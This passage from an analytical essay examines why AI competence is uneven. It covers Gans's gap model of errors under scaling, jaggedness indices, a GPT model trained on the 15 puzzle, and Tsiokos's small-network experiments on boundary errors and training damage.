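The table applies this formula with two standards. One is fixed at the average error before scaling, and the other is always twice the current average.

| Density of known points | Average error | Tasks above the starting average | Tasks above twice the current average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 39% | 12% |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 12% | 12% |
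| 3 times | 0.33 | 3.8% | 12% |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 0.0006% | 12% |

Tripling the density cuts the average error to a third and the number of failures to about a tenth. At ten times the density, only about one task in 180,000 still fails. Failures measured against a fixed standard therefore disappear much faster than the average error falls. Gans uses the model partly to explain why surprising failures remain while benchmark scores improve, and this result weakens that explanation.

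The last column is constant because its standard gets stricter as the system improves. That could happen in practice if people give better systems more demanding work. If their tolerance for error shrinks as fast as the average error, they will see the same share of failures from every new system.

The decline could also be slow as language models grow, because the gap model does not specify how many parameters a given density requires. If the average error fell at the same rate as the size term in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, tripling the density would take about 25 times the parameters, and a tenfold increase would take about 870 times. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters, as Llama 2 does, would only slightly more than double the density. Many failures could then persist across the sizes that developers build.

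Researchers who measure jaggedness have to make the same choice between absolute and relative differences. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose an absolute measure in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They express a model's score on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and define the jaggedness index as the standard deviation of these scores. In their illustration, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scores 2.29 and 0.47, which gives 0.91. Two tasks are too few to judge the models in general. In Gans's model, the standard deviation of the errors is always about 89% of their average, so the system would become smoother with scale by an absolute measure but stay equally jagged by a relative one.

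New points can only shorten the gap around a task, so no task's expected error rises in this model. But the expected error is an average over all the random walks that fit the known points, so the answer to a particular task can still get worse, which is consistent with the examples on which larger BERT models did worse than smaller ones. Suppose the right answers at positions 0 to 4 are 0, 3, 0, 3 and 0. A system given only the answers at positions 0 and 4 will answer 0 at position 2, which is correct. A system also given the answers at positions 1 and 3 will answer 3, which is wrong, although the expected error there has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

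### Density that varies between tasks

If the density is the same everywhere, long gaps arise only by chance, and all large stretches of the line have about the same average error. The model therefore can't produce a broad weakness like the multilingual region on the Llama 2 maps. It also doesn't fit the results of Kelly and colleagues, who found that 73% of the wrong answers were in visual perception. Gans mentions an extension in which the density varies along the line, and notes that this would produce hard regions that persist at large scale.

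How long local failures persist depends on where the new points fall. Suppose one region has a hundredth of the density of the others, so its average error is 100 times as high. If scaling multiplies the density by the same factor everywhere, the region's error will fall to the others' starting level once that factor is 100. Its failures last much longer, but they still disappear eventually. They are permanent only if new points hardly ever fall in the region, perhaps because the training text contains almost nothing relevant. With this addition, the model resembles the quantization theory, in which models learn skills in order of frequency.

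*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives an extreme example of uneven coverage. Bhatia trained a small GPT model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new random puzzles. But it failed a puzzle that was one move from the solution, and when the puzzle was already solved, it made several moves instead of stopping. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

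The training puzzles were sampled uniformly at random from all possible arrangements. But almost all arrangements are well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A million training puzzles would probably include none of these, and a hundred million would include only about 33. The network had seen the final move of every training solution, but it had almost certainly never seen a nearly solved puzzle as a starting position. Coverage can therefore be even by one measure of similarity but have a large gap by another, and the relevant measure is the one that matches how the network generalises.

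A developer who knows where the gaps are can fill them with fewer resources than scaling everything would take. Gans proves that a new point in the middle of a gap lowers the average error in proportion to the square of the gap's length. On the bridge, an extra pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span would reduce the walker's average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while one in each 2-metre span would reduce it only to 6.6. The plain average would be 3.3 metres in both cases, so a developer using a benchmark that weights all spans equally would have no reason to prefer the first option. This agrees with the EvalTree experiment, in which training examples aimed at a model's weaknesses worked better than general ones.

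### A task with two known layers

In a large language model, it is hard to tell whether an error comes from missing coverage or from something else. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, therefore designed a task small enough to check completely. In each round, a network reads a board of four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. The lower layer of the task consists of adding up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1, measured in twelfths, to control a hidden switch that starts in the off position:

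| Total in slot 1 | Category of the board | Effect on the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Low | Turns it off |
| 13–23 | Neutral | None |
| 24–36 | High | Turns it on |

The network must predict the category of the next board. If the switch is off, the probabilities are 50% low, 25% neutral and 25% high. If it is on, they are 25% low, 25% neutral and 50% high. The correct prediction after a neutral board can therefore depend on the boards before it.

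Tsiokos trained networks of about 40,000 parameters on the predictions alone, using three random seeds. On ordinary sequences, their average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 bits for a predictor that knows only the current board. But on some specially constructed sequences, they put about 25 percentage points of probability on the wrong categories. A network with the switch in the wrong position would make an error of the same size.

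The networks learned the lower layer unevenly. Probes could read the slot 1 total from the networks' activations on 26–37% of boards before training and on 97–98% after. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%, though some of that information may remain in a form that simple probes miss. In a version of the task where all five slots affected the prediction, the probes read each total correctly 88–95% of the time.

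In a later round of experiments, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible sets of slot totals. The three networks misclassified 58, 328 and 87 of them. Of these 473 errors, 433 occurred where the slot 1 total was 11–13 or 23–25, close to a boundary between categories. Fewer than 4% of the possible sets have such totals. The other 40 errors occurred at slot 1 totals of 9 and 10, just below the lower boundary.

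### Errors that coverage does not explain

In Gans's model, the random walk is equally rough everywhere, so a task's difficulty depends only on its distance from a known point. In this experiment, the errors were concentrated at the boundaries, where neighbouring totals require different answers (for example, 12 is low and 13 is neutral). A shortage of examples does not seem to be the main cause, because adding more boards with boundary totals did not reliably reduce the errors.

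Coverage probably matters for long sequences. Eight neutral boards in a row come up by chance only about once in 65,000 attempts. Errors on long sequences were smaller after Tsiokos added such runs to the training, although other settings changed at the same time. Even then, none of the nine networks trained only on predictions met the study's accuracy standard.

Other comparisons used the same training boards and changed one thing at a time. The table shows the number of misread boards for each of the three seeds.

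| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the network's own estimates of the totals into its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Supply the exact totals as separate categories instead of as numbers | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Train on the exact probabilities instead of randomly drawn outcomes | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |

Missing coverage cannot explain these differences, because the networks saw the same boards. Gans could count a better connection or format as a higher density, since λ can represent any improvement in coverage, including better internal representations. But λ would then just be another name for reliability, and the model would be much harder to test.

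Further training can also damage what a network already knows, whereas in Gans's model new knowledge never displaces old knowledge. Tsiokos started with networks that calculated the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases. After a single training step on the prediction task, they were correct in only 393, 5 and 518 cases. With one-tenth the learning rate, they were still correct in at least 1,468 cases. Much of the damage therefore depended on the size of the step.

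Shu (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, proposes a rival theory, that jaggedness arises because training spends a limited budget of updates unevenly across abilities. The theory predicts that scaling need not remove the unevenness if the training objective is narrow, and that adding an objective for a neglected ability can revive it. Tsiokos's results only partly support the second prediction. When the networks also had to output the slot totals, probes could recover all five, but the networks became worse at the main task, misreading 473 to 815 boards, compared with 58 to 328 for those trained on predictions alone.

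Tsiokos examined 162 sequences in detail and found errors above the study's limit in 42 of them. In 20 of those, the network had misread the current board, and in three the problem was linked to its memory of earlier boards. The other 19 had no identifiable cause. Some networks that received the exact totals also failed a few of the tests. All the networks for this task had the same architecture, so the experiment can't show whether larger ones would make fewer of these errors.
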